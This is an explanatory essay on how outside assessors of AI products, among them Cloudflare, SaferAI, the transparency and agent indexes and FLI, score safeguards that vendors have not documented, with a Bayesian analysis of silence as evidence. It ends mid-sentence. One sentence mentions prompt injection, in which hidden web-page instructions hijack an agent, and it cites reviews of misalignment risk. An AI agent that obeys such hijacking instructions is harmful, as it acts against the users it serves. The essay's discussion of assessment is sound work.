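# Should external AI assessors treat undocumented safeguards as absent?

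## What an outside assessor can see, and what a vendor's silence can mean

An external assessment is a rating of an AI product, or of its vendor's practices, made by someone outside the vendor for other people to use. Such assessments cover chatbots, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) and the companies that train the underlying models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most such assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use.

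Much of what readers want from these ratings concerns *safeguards*, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI product, such as a misuse filter, testing before release or a limit on how long the vendor keeps users' data. Vendors describe only some of their safeguards in public. A safeguard is *undocumented* when the assessor has found no public statement about it either way. The assessor must then decide whether to score it as missing, unknown or probably there.

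### Who makes the assessments, and who uses them

An *external assessor* is any person or organization outside the vendor that rates its product or practices so that others can use the ratings. Some are academics. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and hoped to help policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors press for more openness. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

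Security companies rate AI applications for their customers. Cloudflare (2025) introduced two five-point scores to help security, IT and legal teams decide how to handle AI tools that employees started using without permission. Netskope's *Cloud Confidence Index (CCI) Score* similarly grades applications by their readiness for business use. A buyer's purchasing officer who reads a vendor's security page before signing a contract is also an external assessor, working for one client.

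Most of these assessments are *unsolicited ratings*, which an assessor issues without the rated party's request and often without its cooperation. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23 percent replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to the nine companies it assessed, and five returned it.

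### What assessors read, and what stays inside the company

Assessors work mostly from *public vendor material*, meaning anything the vendor has published for anyone to read, including system cards (a developer's own reports on what a model can do and how the developer tested it), policies, security pages and certificates. Staufer and colleagues read documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents, and opened accounts where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. Cloudflare's *Application Library* describes a more automated method, in which software crawls vendors' trust centers, privacy policies and compliance documents, language models extract the relevant facts, and human analysts review each score before publication. The Future of Life Institute uses more sources, adding press reports, benchmark results and executives' testimony to its survey.

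None of this usually gives an assessor the vendor's unpublished test results. It also doesn't reveal which employees can open customers' files, what the monitoring logs recorded last month, or how many people work on safety and whether they can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff among the things a serious auditor would need. They add that public accounts of a test rarely give its precise conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Its reviewers instead look at a related but different matter, how companies assess cybersecurity risks.

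The few cases in which a vendor has shared private evidence give some idea of how much the public record leaves out. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, separates the public from the nonpublic evidence behind a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic issued in February 2026. The public evidence included the report, a system card and the reviewers' own measurements. Anthropic's private supplement added an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic went further and supplied a private version of its August report along with extensive other data.

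This kind of access comes with conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. An assessor who relies on public vendor material needs nobody's permission to publish but has far less information.

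### Five findings on one safeguard

One common safeguard is a data-retention limit, which requires the vendor to delete users' prompts and files after a set period. Some assessors score it directly. Cloudflare, for example, awards 0.5 points if the vendor keeps nothing, 0.4 for a documented 30-day limit, and less for longer limits. An assessor who looks for such a limit can reach any of five findings.

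| Finding | What the assessor has | Example: a retention limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documented with evidence | A public statement and some support beyond the vendor's word | The vendor publishes a 30-day limit and an outside auditor's report on its deletion process |
| Asserted without evidence | A public statement alone | The vendor promises deletion after 30 days in its privacy policy and offers nothing to back the promise |
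| Undocumented | No public statement either way | The vendor explains what data it collects and never mentions how long it keeps them |
| Confirmed absent | Positive evidence that the safeguard does not exist | The vendor writes that it keeps conversations indefinitely |
| Not applicable | A product on which the safeguard has nothing to act | Customers run the model on their own machines and no data reach the vendor |

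The line between evidence and assertion is less sharp than it looks in the table. A certificate is some evidence, but its value depends on what the auditor examined, and the public often sees only the badge. Staufer and colleagues cite HubSpot, a business-software company that reports a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) of its agent product but publishes neither the method nor the results. This is stronger evidence than a bare promise but much weaker than a test report. A claim such as a 30-day limit is at least specific enough to be false. On the risk of losing control of AI systems, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) finds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

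*Confirmed absence* needs positive evidence, either the vendor's own admission or a test. A tester can confirm that a product has no second login step by opening an account, but not by finding no mention of one in the help pages. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information, "None" for a confirmed absence and "Not applicable" where the field is irrelevant to the agent. Of their 240 entries about safety, which cover such things as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents, 135 have no public information. Someone who read all 135 as absences would conclude that more than half of the precautions and records the team looked for do not exist, which the index does not support.

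Assessors can also easily misuse "not applicable". A vendor that receives a prompt and deletes it immediately has a retention limit of zero days and deserves credit for it. "Not applicable" is the right label for a retention limit when customers download the model and run it offline, because the vendor never holds their prompts.

Each finding also applies to one product on one date. Cloudflare scores the account tiers of an application separately, and says one advantage of ChatGPT's Team tier over the cheaper ones is that customers can configure retention windows. An assessor who asks whether "the company" limits retention may therefore get an answer that is true of one tier but wrong for the user's. The same problem arises when an assessor treats a company's research as evidence about a particular product. Perplexity has published work on defending against prompt injection, in which hidden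 instructions on a web page hijack an agent, yet Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, the company's browser agent.

### Why a safeguard may be undocumented

An assessor may find no public description of a safeguard for five ordinary reasons. The safeguard may not exist. It may exist but be undocumented, for example because an engineer set old records to delete automatically years ago and nobody told the people who draft the privacy policy. The vendor may keep it secret; Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as grounds for withholding some safety information. The vendor may describe it only to customers or regulators, for example in a contract or in a security file that buyers can read under a confidentiality agreement. Or the vendor may have published it and the assessor missed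 the page.

These reasons for silence fit some safeguards better than others. A vendor might plausibly keep the exact trigger of a misuse filter secret because an attacker could use it, but secrecy is a poor explanation for not mentioning a 30-day retention limit, which would give an attacker little help and might win the vendor some customers.

A missed page is the assessor's failure, while the other four are facts about the vendor, so it helps to measure them separately. The *documentation rate* is the share of vendors with a given safeguard that publicly say they have it. *Search sensitivity* is the share of those public statements that the assessor's search finds. Suppose 80 of 100 vendors limit retention and 60 of those 80 announce it. The documentation rate is 75 percent. If the assessor finds 54 of the 60 announcements, search sensitivity is 90 percent. The assessor would then list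 26 vendors with a real limit as undocumented, because 20 never announced it and the search missed the announcements of the other 6.

Real searches are incomplete. Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation in English and Mandarin and warn that they may understate the safety practices of developers who publish in other languages. The number of blank fields in their index is also slightly uncertain. The paper reports 227 out of 1,350, whereas the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports 198, presumably from a different version of the data.

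There is also direct evidence that vendors know more than they publish. In 2024 the transparency index used reports that companies submitted on request about their own practices, whereas a year earlier it had relied on public information. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This result should be applied to safeguards with caution, because much of the new information concerned computing power and usage policies. In several cases companies disclosed that they did not use human labor to create training data, so the earlier silence had sometimes concealed the absence of a practice as well as the existence of one.

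### Three questions inside one score

An assessor looking at a vendor's limit on how long it keeps customer data could be asking what the vendor has shown, whether the limit exists, or whether anyone should rely on it. The answers can differ. A vendor may delete everything after 30 days but have shown no evidence of it. A marketing team pasting in text it is about to publish can use the product whether or not the limit exists, while a hospital with patient notes might reasonably refuse until the vendor puts the limit in a contract.

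A single score tends to combine these three questions. Cloudflare applies what can be called the *zero rule*, which gives an undocumented safeguard zero points, the same as a missing one. Cloudflare says the score measures confidence, and that although an application may have good internal practices, the company cannot express confidence in practices that nobody has publicly documented. It adds that a customer might find the lack of a documented retention policy acceptable and allow the application anyway. Used this way, the score reflects what the vendor has shown. But Cloudflare also plans to let customers block or redirect traffic based on the score, and a customer who does so without opening the breakdown is deciding whether to rely on an application by how much its vendor has published.

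The Future of Life Institute says that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor strategy and implementation. A low grade may therefore reflect either one.

There are two ways to be wrong about whether a safeguard exists. *False absence* is treating a safeguard as missing when it exists, and *false presence* is treating it as existing when it does not. A score of zero is neither, as long as everyone reads it as "not shown". It becomes a false absence when a reader takes it to mean that the vendor keeps data forever and the vendor does not. For instance, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI disclosed enough about its retention and deletion policy to earn the point and that Anthropic did not. That result measures disclosure against a set standard, not how long either company keeps data.

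Assessors can publish their uncertainty along with the score. A *score range* gives the lowest and highest possible scores, which come from counting all undocumented items as absent and then as present. For example, an assessment might give one point for each of ten safeguards. If a product has six documented safeguards, one confirmed absence and three undocumented items, it scores 6 under the zero rule and its score range is 6 to 9. A *confidence grade* separately rates the quality of the evidence behind a score, so readers can distinguish a 6 based on audited reports from a 6 based on a sales page.

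Knowing that a safeguard exists does not show whether it works well. A vendor can enforce a 30-day deletion rule on its main database while copies survive in backups or with a subcontractor. A user who requests her data and receives conversations from two years ago learns that the limit failed in her case, but not whether the company lacks a rule or has one that it does not carry out. Public vendor material seldom helps, because policy pages describe what should happen and the deletion logs are private. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

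## How current AI assessments score missing information

Five assessments from 2025 and 2026 treat missing information differently, partly because their makers wanted to measure different things. Scoring missing information as zero is easy to defend in an index of openness but much harder in a rating of safety. Several of the assessors define their terms carefully when explaining their methods but word their headline findings more loosely.

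### Zero points for whatever a vendor has not published

Cloudflare, which sells network security, openly applies the zero rule "with no further assumptions or guesswork". It reads policies, compliance documents, incident reports and model cards (short documents that describe a model's design, training data and limits). It decided against large-scale red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product misbehave, because it considers such tests hard to run consistently over time. A vendor therefore can't make up for missing documentation by performing well in a test.

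Each application receives an Application Confidence Score for general business-software practice and a Gen-AI Confidence Score for risks specific to AI, both out of five. The general score includes the rubric line on data retention, and the AI score includes the line on training.

| Rubric line | What the vendor has published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention | It keeps no data | 0.5 |
| | It keeps data for 30 days | 0.4 |
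| | It keeps data for 60 days | 0.3 |
| | It keeps data for 90 days | 0.1 |
| | No documented retention window | 0 |
| Training on users' prompts | It trains on them only if the user explicitly opts in | 2 |
| | Users can opt out | 1 |
| | Users cannot opt out | 0 |

On retention, a vendor scores zero if it discloses nothing. On training, the zero is meant for a known bad practice, but the general rule also gives it to a vendor that discloses nothing. A vendor that admits to training on every prompt therefore gets the same score as one that never does but hasn't said so. The two lines also differ in how many points are at stake. A vendor that trains on prompts only with explicit permission and deletes everything after 30 days, but has published neither fact, loses 2 points out of 5 on one score and 0.4 out of 5 on the other.

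A vendor can even be denied credit for something it has documented because other information is missing. Cloudflare gives one point for a "published safety framework and bug bounty" (a bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws). To earn it, a vendor needs both detailed public security documentation and either a policy for reporting vulnerabilities or a documented process for handling incidents, with an archive of security advisories. Cloudflare's example is Lovable, whose product builds software from written instructions. Lovable has a security page but seems to lack many of the other items, so it gets no credit for the page.

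Cloudflare says that it rates its own confidence, not risk. This is a sound defense of the zero rule, because a lack of confidence reflects the assessor's evidence. But Cloudflare also presents the scores as measures of risk. In the same post, it describes a score of 1 as "the most risky". When Cloudflare (2025) launched the scorecards on September 23, it advertised "transparent risk ratings". In its follow-up post, it told security teams they could use the scores to "spot high-risk tools at a glance".

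Cloudflare's later documentation renames the results the Application Posture Score and the Generative AI Posture Score, and describes the scorecards as "automated risk assessment". A company's security posture is the actual state of its defenses, which a missing web page does not reveal. The documentation still says that a missing system card lowers the score, but it no longer states the general rule that anything undisclosed gets zero. A customer who reads only the later version could easily mistake a low score for a finding about the product.

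Many of the vendors that Cloudflare scores are also its customers and partners, and Cloudflare gives this as a reason to be as fair and accountable as possible. Always scoring missing information as zero leaves an analyst less room to favor a customer than estimating what the customer probably does. Vendors who think a score is wrong can send in documents, but Cloudflare does not say whether unpublished documents count.

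The example scores cover only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all publish a great deal, so they show little about how the rule treats obscure vendors. ChatGPT's free tier received an AI score of 1.0 and its Enterprise tier 4.0, while every Anthropic tier received 5.0. Scoring a small company with a good product and little documentation would be a more useful test.

### Scoring a single document

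SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, reads much less material, but more closely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These are corporate policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from a company's most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons. The team adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power and scored every company on every criterion, making 780 judgments.

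A company scores 0 percent if it does not mention a criterion and 10 percent if it barely acknowledges it. The higher scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. The steps are finer near the bottom because the team thought that distinguishing absence from minimal presence requires more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. The team also defines 0 percent as "no evidence" that the company has considered the matter, which can only mean no evidence in the framework, because the team did not score anything else.

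Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out model cards and research papers, although SaferAI's 2024 edition had drawn on all public documents. They give three reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may record something the company did once. Large companies could gain an advantage simply because they publish more. Model cards also vary in depth, even within one company. To illustrate the first reason, they cite open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention it, an outsider cannot tell whether the practice continues or was an experiment that ended.

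This is a reasonable way to score commitments, but a practice can get 0 percent because it is missing from the document under review, even if the company has described it publicly elsewhere. The choice of documents can also change the rankings. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, whereas AI Lab Watch, a ranking that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments.

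Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The team also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the 12 companies had published. Most companies could therefore publish much more than they do.

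Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong but unpublished practices might score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but the researchers see that exposure as the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. They conclude that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

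The defense justifies a low mark for the document, but it doesn't establish what happens inside the company. The team sometimes goes further in its summary, as when it reports that "independent oversight mechanisms are largely absent". That claim rests partly on the scores for involving internal auditors, where seven of the 12 companies received 0 percent. Six of the 12 are publicly traded or belong to publicly traded groups, so at least one of the seven does too, and it very probably has internal auditors of some kind. Those auditors may never look at AI risk, but the zero shows only that the framework doesn't give them a role.

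### When openness is the thing being measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because it measures disclosure. Wan and colleagues award or withhold one point on each of 100 indicators, most of which concern whether a company has made some piece of information public. They can therefore give a zero for missing information without guessing about the company's practices. Midjourney and Mistral, for instance, earned no points on the 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, though both companies clearly used data and computers to train their models.

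Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and discussed the 138 cases out of 1,300 in which they disagreed. The team can still give a zero by mistake if it misses a published page, as it sometimes did before companies replied to their draft scores.

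A few of the indicators cover what a developer does as well as what it discloses. One is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty. Finding no mention of one is nearly enough to show that it doesn't exist, since a bounty that nobody can find is hardly public. Another is whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before the developer deploys a model. Such a body could exist without any public mention, so a reader who takes a zero to mean that nobody reviews the model could be making a false absence error, even though the zero is a fair score for disclosure.

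Because of the same distinction, a company could score well here and badly under Cloudflare's rubric. As worded, the transparency indicator on data retention is met if a policy is public, so a vendor that openly keeps conversations forever could earn the point. Cloudflare's rubric gives points only for retention periods of 90 days or less.

Wan and colleagues also address cases where the company itself lacks the information, which the other assessors mostly do not address. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider may not know how much electricity its training run used. In the 2025 edition, the developer can earn the point by saying it lacks the figure and naming the party that holds it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. The researchers made this change partly in response to conversations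 with companies.

Under this rule, a company that says "we don't know, but our cloud provider does" scores better than one that says nothing. The reader still does not learn the figure but does learn whom to ask. One drawback is that a company's total no longer equals the number of facts it has made public. The rule would also work poorly for rating safeguards. A vendor that admits it does not know whether a subcontractor deletes old backups may deserve credit for openness, but the admission does not make its customers' data any safer.

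The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide spread to how much each company prioritizes transparency. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but that comparison needs care because they kept only nine indicators unchanged between the two editions and made some of the others stricter.

### Recording a blank without turning it into a score

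The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) has no overall score, so it doesn't assign points to missing information. It distinguishes between "None found", "None" and "Not applicable". During annotation, annotators could also write "UNSURE" when information might exist, and were supposed to use "None found" only when confident that there was no public information. Another annotator reviewed each entry, and the team used a language model with web search to look for errors. "None found" therefore reflects a fairly careful search, but the search could still have missed something.

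The team says it uses separate codes for missing information and known absence to guard against misuse. Someone could quote the index selectively to make a product look worse than it is or to make weak safety measures look acceptable, and the distinction makes this harder.

The index's gaps were mostly in its safety fields, 56 percent of which were blank, compared with about 8 percent of the other fields (92 of 1,110). The share of blank safety fields was higher for business workflow agents (66 percent) and browser agents (60 percent) than for chat products (44 percent). Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

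These counts could mean that developers neglect safety, or that they do the work and publish little about it. The counts also depend on the team's definitions. Tests of an underlying model do not normally count as tests of the agent built on it, so an agent can have a blank field for safety evaluations even though the company that supplied its model has tested the model and published a long system card. Excluding those tests is sensible because an agent with access to email and a web browser can cause harm that a test of the model alone would miss.

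A blank doesn't always mean a safeguard is missing. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents and reported vulnerabilities, which the team found for eight of the 30 agents. Finding none for the other 22 may be a good sign. Scoring every blank in the index as zero would penalize agents for having no recorded incidents.

Even with separate codes, findings can be worded more strongly than the evidence supports. In one heading of the paper, the team writes that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default to users or third parties, but the count below it is of 21 agents with no *documented* default. Some of them might tell users that they are AI in every conversation. A short test of each product would settle the question, but the team did not test behavior. The researchers are more careful about the five agents from companies incorporated in China. Only one had a published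 safety framework, and only one had documented compliance with recognized standards, but the researchers add that compliance may exist without public documentation.

### Leaving silence to expert judgment

The Future of Life Institute has no fixed rule for missing information. For its Summer 2026 index, staff compiled grading sheets with evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the company's overall grade.

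Its 35-question survey was meant to fill gaps in the public record on subjects such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't answer can lose marks both for that and for the gaps its answers might have filled.

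Where the staff found nothing, they often wrote "Not Mentioned", as they did for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral in the row on tests for biological and chemical risks. All three received an F for risk assessment. So did Z.ai, whose evaluation details are listed as not mentioned in the same row. The institute writes in its summary that these companies "offer little to no substance to assess". That would be a good reason to withhold a grade, but the institute gave them an F, which is worth zero points on its scale. In this domain, expert judgment seems to have produced much the same result as Cloudflare's fixed rule.

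Reviewers did not always treat missing information the same way. The institute reports that it assessed the weaker companies' governance and accountability largely on an absence of evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that no cases of retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported either. All three companies still received an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much each reviewer deducted for missing information.

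To limit one source of error, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and explained that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them. An American company that publishes no safety policy departs from its main competitors' practice, which may not be true of a Chinese company.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. The institute cautions that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, which matters most for the lowest-ranked companies because there was least to read about them. Yet the summary says without qualification that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". That finding is partly based on the poor results of Mistral's models on safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests that need no cooperation from the company. Mistral's F for risk assessment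 is much weaker evidence about what the company does.

### A promise can earn what silence loses

Under both Cloudflare's rubric and the transparency index, a vendor can get credit for a published data-retention policy without the assessor checking whether it deletes the data. A vendor that deleted customers' data after 30 days but never said so would get no points for retention under Cloudflare's rubric. One that promised to delete data after 30 days but kept everything would get 0.4 points, and the transparency index would also favor it because it had published a policy.

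The other two assessors that give marks acknowledge the same problem. The Future of Life Institute has to trust official company reports, and Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value. The SaferAI team acknowledges that it may overrate companies that make detailed commitments but don't keep them. Its example is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A method that scores only the framework can reward the commitment but can't penalize the failure to keep it. The team also gives lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". This is reasonable because a vague commitment binds nobody, but a company that is candid about its uncertainty can score lower than one that overpromises.

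A public claim still arguably deserves more credit than silence, because journalists, customers and regulators can hold a company to what it has published. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling et al.). This justifies giving an unverified claim some credit, but not full marks, which would treat it as confirmed.

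Silence about a failure can work in the vendor's favor. Cloudflare deducts the full point for security reports and incident history if a serious breach exposed customer data in the last two years, but only if the company has publicly acknowledged it. Its example is the genetic-testing company 23andMe, where a 2023 attack exposed users' data. The acknowledgment requirement protects vendors from deductions based on rumor, but it also means that a vendor that kept quiet about a similar breach would keep its point.

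Evidence from outside the company can correct some of this. The institute uses investigative journalism and court cases as well as company documents. Its reviewers marked Meta down on whistleblowing despite a reasonable written policy, because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticizing it. Such corrections depend on someone having investigated. Reporters follow Meta closely, but few will ever look into a small vendor that sells a tool to an accounting department.

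### The five assessments compared

| Assessment | What the assessors read | What they do when they find nothing | What they say the result means | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's confidence scores | Public policies, security pages, certificates, model cards and incident reports | Give zero points for that component | Confidence in the application, though later descriptions speak of risk and posture | In the published examples, AI scores from 1.0 to 5.0 |
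| SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues | Each company's safety framework and no other document | Give 0 percent for that criterion | How adequate the risk management in the framework is, taken at face value | 8 to 34 percent, median 18 percent |
| Transparency index, by Wan and colleagues | Reports from seven companies, public sources for six | Withhold the point, unless the company says it lacks the information and names who holds it | How open the company is | 14 to 95 out of 100, average 40.69 |
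| Agent index, by Staufer and colleagues | Public documents, websites, demos and product interfaces | Write "None found" and give no score | What developers have made public about each agent | No information in 227 of 1,350 fields, including 135 of 240 safety fields |
| AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute | Public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of nine companies answered | Often write "Not Mentioned" and leave the grade to each expert | How responsibly the company develops and deploys AI, with poor transparency hard to separate from poor practice | F to C+ |

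## What silence shows about whether a safeguard exists

An assessor who finds nothing about a safeguard can still estimate how likely it is to exist. The estimate depends on how common the safeguard is among similar vendors, how often vendors that have it say so, and how good the search was. The assessor often has to guess some of these, but even rough guesses help to show how strongly the lack of documentation suggests that the safeguard is absent.

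### Calculating the probability

Suppose 600 out of 1,000 vendors limit how long they keep customers' data. Of those 600, 80 percent say so publicly, and the assessor finds every statement. That makes 480 vendors with a documented limit and 520 without one. Of those 520 vendors, 400 have no limit and 120 have one they never announced. If the assessor finds nothing about a vendor's limit, there is therefore a 120 in 520 chance, or 23 percent, that the vendor has one.

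The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the vendor has the safeguard, as estimated before the search. Let *d* be the documentation rate and *s* the search sensitivity. If no vendor claims a safeguard that it lacks, the probability that the safeguard exists when the assessor has found nothing is:

p(1 − ds) / [p(1 − ds) + (1 − p)]

If a vendor has the safeguard, *ds* is the chance that it publishes a statement and the assessor's search finds it. So 1 − *ds* is the chance that such a vendor looks silent, and *p*(1 − *ds*) is the share of all vendors that have the safeguard and look silent. The last term, 1 − *p*, is the share of vendors without the safeguard, who all look silent because they make no false claims. The formula divides the silent vendors that have the safeguard by all the silent vendors.

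The table starts each time from a prior probability of 0.6.

| Situation | Documentation rate | Search sensitivity | Probability that the safeguard exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most vendors announce it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Few vendors announce it | 0.3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Most announce it, but the search misses some pages | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Nearly all announce it | 0.98 | 1 | 0.03 |

Silence is strong evidence of absence only where one would expect a vendor with the safeguard to say so. An assessor who treats every blank as an absence would be wrong about 3 percent of the silent vendors in the last row and about half of those in the second row.

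A poor search skews the estimate most when nearly all vendors publish their safeguards. If search sensitivity in the last row fell from 100 to 85 percent, the probability would rise from 3 to 20 percent. Most vendors that had the safeguard but seemed silent would then have announced it on a page the assessor missed.

How common a safeguard is among similar vendors also matters. If nine in ten have it and 80 percent of those announce it, a silent vendor still has a 64 percent chance of having it, even if the search missed nothing. If only one in ten has it and 30 percent of those announce it, silence lowers the chance only from 10 percent to 7, so the low figure mostly reflects how unlikely the safeguard was to begin with.

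### Where the inputs can go wrong

The prior is hard to estimate from public material alone. Suppose a perfect search finds a documented retention limit for 48 percent of vendors. That could mean that 60 percent have a limit and 80 percent of those document it, or that 96 percent have a limit and half of those document it. A silent vendor would have a 23 percent chance of having a limit in the first case and a 92 percent chance in the second. An assessor can't distinguish the two cases by counting published statements more carefully, and would need other evidence, such as an audit or a test of a sample of silent vendors.

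The documentation rate also varies between vendors. If a company lists forty security controls on its website and leaves out one, a reader has some reason to think it lacks that one. The reader has much less reason to think so if the website consists of a price list and a contact form. With a prior of 0.6 and a perfect search, the chance that an undocumented safeguard exists is 7 percent if the vendor announces 95 percent of what it has, and 57 percent if it announces 10 percent. So each blank may be the weakest evidence of absence for the vendors with the most blanks. But a vendor that publishes little may also have fewer safeguards, for example because it is small and has no security staff, and that would lower the prior.

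Ten blanks from one vendor are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because they may all result from one decision, such as never hiring anyone to write documentation.

The formula also assumes that vendors make no false claims. If a quarter of the 400 vendors without a retention limit claimed to have one, only 300 of them would be silent, and the chance that a silent vendor has a limit would rise from 23 to 29 percent. Without false claims, every published claim would be true, but here only 83 percent would be. If vendors without the safeguard claimed it as often as vendors with it, the assessor could learn nothing from either a claim or silence.

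False claims can be very common. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* examined medical studies reported as assigning patients to treatments at random, and only about 7 percent met the criteria for random assignment. That is an extreme case, and some of the researchers who ran the studies may have misunderstood the term "randomized". AI vendors could make similar mistakes with words like "anonymized" or "red-teamed", which have no single agreed meaning.

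### Absence of evidence as evidence of absence

When someone has made a real search for something that would probably have left traces, finding none is evidence that it is absent. The motto popular among statisticians, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is wrong in such cases if taken literally. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited, so someone who looks and finds none should think a visit less likely than before.

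If finding a statement would raise the probability that a safeguard exists, finding nothing must lower it, because the probability before a search is the average of the probabilities that could follow it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first retention example, the assessor has a 48 percent chance of finding a statement and becoming certain that the limit exists, and a 52 percent chance of finding nothing and dropping to 23 percent. The weighted average is 60 percent, the same as the assessor's starting probability.

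Stephens attaches conditions to the argument that also apply to vendors. The assessor must have looked, because one who never opened the privacy policy learns nothing from not having read about retention. The assessor must also consider background knowledge about why evidence might be missing. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the absence of tracks is no evidence that the bear stayed away. Similarly, if a vendor's lawyers forbid any public description of its monitoring, its documentation rate for monitoring is zero, and its silence should not change the assessor's prior. Stephens adds that the argument shows only which way belief should move, not how far.

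Most of the philosophical disagreement is about how strongly absent evidence counts as evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober interprets the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" charitably, as meaning that absent evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. His main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies that the real difficulty is agreeing on how weak the evidence is. The chance of missing a creature that did exist depends on where it lived, whether any of its remains fossilized and where the expedition dug. Investigators who disagree about these will draw different conclusions from the same failed dig, and they have no neutral way to decide whether the creature never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

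Strevens points out that finding a fossil does not raise this problem. A form that never existed cannot leave a fossil, so everyone can agree that a fossil proves the form existed, even if they disagree about how likely the find was.

Assessors face a similar imbalance. Two of them can easily agree about a vendor that has published a retention limit and still disagree about one that has published nothing. With a prior of 0.6 and a search that would find any published limit, an assessor who expects 90 percent of vendors with a limit to announce it should put the chance that a silent vendor has one at 13 percent, and an assessor who expects 20 percent to announce it should put that chance at 55 percent. Both have reasoned correctly. They would give the vendor the same score under a fixed scoring rule such as Cloudflare's, because the rule ignores their disagreement.

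The problem is easier to solve for vendors than for fossils, however, because assessors can repeat a search with a different method and follow up with vendors that documented nothing to find out what they actually do. Where someone has done this, assessors can estimate the documentation rate and search sensitivity from evidence.

### How much a careful search misses

Wan and colleagues ran such a check on their own searching for the 2025 transparency index. Six companies had sent no report: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The researchers searched these companies' websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings for information on each of the 100 indicators. An AI agent they had built on Anthropic's Claude 4 model searched separately, under the same restrictions on sources. The researchers then compared the two sets of findings and marked which,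 if either, had more relevant information on each indicator.

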